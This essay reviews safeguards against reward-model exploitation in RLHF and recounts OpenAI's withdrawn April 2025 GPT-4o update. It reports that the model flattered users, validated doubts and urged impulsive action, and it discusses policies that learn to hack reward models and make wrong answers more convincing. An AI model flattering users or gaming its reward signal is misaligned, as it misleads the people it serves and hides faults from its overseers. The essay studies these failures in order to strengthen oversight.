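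Compute is less of an obstacle to using ensembles than it was. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists ensembles whose members share most of one network, and methods that average several reward models' parameters into a single model. The Google DeepMind system that needed a tenth of the usual labels in simulation used a shared-network ensemble to bring back the practice of choosing questions on which members disagree. Asghari and colleagues gave each of its 100 members a small random network that training never changes, which probably helps to keep the members' predictions different on answers that nobody has labelled yet. They put the gains from earlier work on choosing informative questions at two to five times, on narrower sets of prompts.

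### Replacing the game score

With a game score, researchers can find out why an agent is playing badly. Ibarz and colleagues distinguished four causes: the reward model doesn't fit the labels, the agent fails to maximise the learned reward, annotators make mistakes, or annotators want something other than a high score. They separated these by comparing human labels with labels computed from the score, and by adding errors to the computed labels at a known rate. Language-model teams have no comparable score, so they usually learn only that people dislike the output.

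Fresh human judgments are the nearest replacement. In the evaluations of Stiennon and colleagues, labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The labellers also rated coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality separately, so a gain on one could not hide a loss on another.

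Such measurements take a lot of work when the differences are small. A team needs about 2,500 comparisons to show that people prefer one policy to another by 52 to 48, with the lead at two standard errors. At two minutes per comparison, that is about 83 hours of reading. Comparing ten versions with a baseline takes over 800 hours.

Automatic measures are cheaper, but they can become unreliable on trained policies. ROUGE scores agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between supervised models' summaries, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from a policy trained with human feedback.

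Human judges also share the blind spots of the people who supplied the training labels, as the copying summarizer of 2019 showed. Using separate evaluators, as Ouyang and colleagues did, guards against the quirks of particular workers but not against preferences that most people have. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites a finding that RLHF can make incorrect answers more convincing, so people may become worse judges of a policy as it trains.

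Developers can ask another language model, but this doesn't settle the matter either. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families, neither of which was part of their ensembles. On maths problems, the correlation between the judges' rankings was 0.42, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. On open-ended prompts it was −0.21, so the judges tended slightly to prefer opposite answers.

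In theory, two imperfect outside judges can reveal the errors that an ensemble's members share, as long as the judges' mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's. One judge's mistake looks like a shared error, but it cancels out on average when the second judge doesn't repeat it. But Afrin and Shihab's guarantee was too loose to be useful with 80 pairs of answers, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

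### Trying to break a reward model

The Atari test that led to persistent exploitation trained new agents on a frozen reward model. Every training run under batched labelling also uses a frozen reward model. A run tests that model only if the team optimizes harder than it intends to in the final system and then judges the result by a measure other than the reward model's score.

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and had people judge the summaries. This showed how far they could trust the reward model, which they couldn't have learned from its accuracy on stored comparisons. All the policies started from the same supervised model, though, so the test didn't cover policies that tended to write differently.

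Best-of-n sampling can check a reward model for exploits with less compute than reinforcement learning, because it needs no training. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, writing and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 29 GPU-days. Reinforcement learning on the larger summarizer of Stiennon and colleagues took 320 GPU-days, though the comparison is rough because the models and hardware differ. Sampling will usually miss exploits that the starting policy writes less than once in 12,500 tries, and reinforcement learning can make those exploits common.

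Another shortcut is to check the policy with a second reward model, as Bai and colleagues did by training each model on half of their comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues found that training against one reward model could fail to improve the score from another trained on the same data. A second model can therefore catch a good deal of exploitation, but not errors that both models share.

More often, researchers score reward models on fixed sets of comparisons, such as the public benchmarks RewardBench and JudgeBench. Afrin and Shihab describe an audit by Eddie Landesberg of how a judge picks the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's overall correlation with the labels badly overstated its value for choosing between answers to the same prompt, because much of that correlation came from differences between prompts. A judge can correlate with the labels by giving higher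 scores to answers to easy questions, even if it can't pick the best answer to a given question.

There is little public evidence that developers run frozen-model tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the company runs before releasing a ChatGPT update: automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations and small trials with users. These all test the finished chat model, and none trains a fresh policy to look for faults in a reward model. OpenAI may run such tests earlier in development, and other companies may too.

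### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Annotators in the Atari experiments saw new behaviour within hours, and the 2019 language-model team wanted to let labellers halt a run that was going wrong. When the reward model is frozen, people usually check the policy's behaviour at the end of the run. In April 2025, OpenAI's checks failed to stop an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

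OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably made this worse by favouring agreeable answers.

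OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer gets 1 point less than a frank one from the primary signal and 2 points more from user ratings. With weights of 80% and 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though neither signal has changed.

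User ratings are about as up to date as labels can be, since they concern a model that people are using. They didn't protect OpenAI here, because many users liked being agreed with. The trial with users had the same weakness because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had trained on. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy.

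The only warning came from experts who tried the model by hand, some of whom said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving and changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday, four days after the release began, OpenAI started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then, ordinary users had already been receiving the bad answers.

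In an earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The later account promised more:

- to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the trial results look good
- to add tests for sycophancy to the release process
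- to give more weight to hands-on testing
- in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its release

These promises restore some human scrutiny, but they apply to finished models, not to training runs. They also let experts overrule measurements, which experts could not do in April 2025. Asking about long-term satisfaction may produce a better signal than a thumbs-up, but it is still a proxy and takes longer to measure.

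| Safeguard | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles and questions chosen by disagreement | Dropped, then restored in research | Questions chosen this way did not beat random ones in 2018 but returned in the simulations of Asghari and colleagues. Ensembles reduce exploitation, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that shared errors survive. |
| Independent measure of quality | Kept in a weaker form | Stiennon and colleagues used fresh human comparisons. Human judges can share the labellers' blind spots, and the two outside judges that Afrin and Shihab compared disagreed on open-ended prompts. |
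| Training a new policy on a frozen reward model as a test | Kept in research | Stiennon and colleagues ran a version of it in 2020. The release checks that OpenAI listed in 2025 do not include it. |
| Watching behaviour and stopping | Dropped as a job for labellers, partly restored before release | OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts in April 2025, then promised to let such doubts block a release. |
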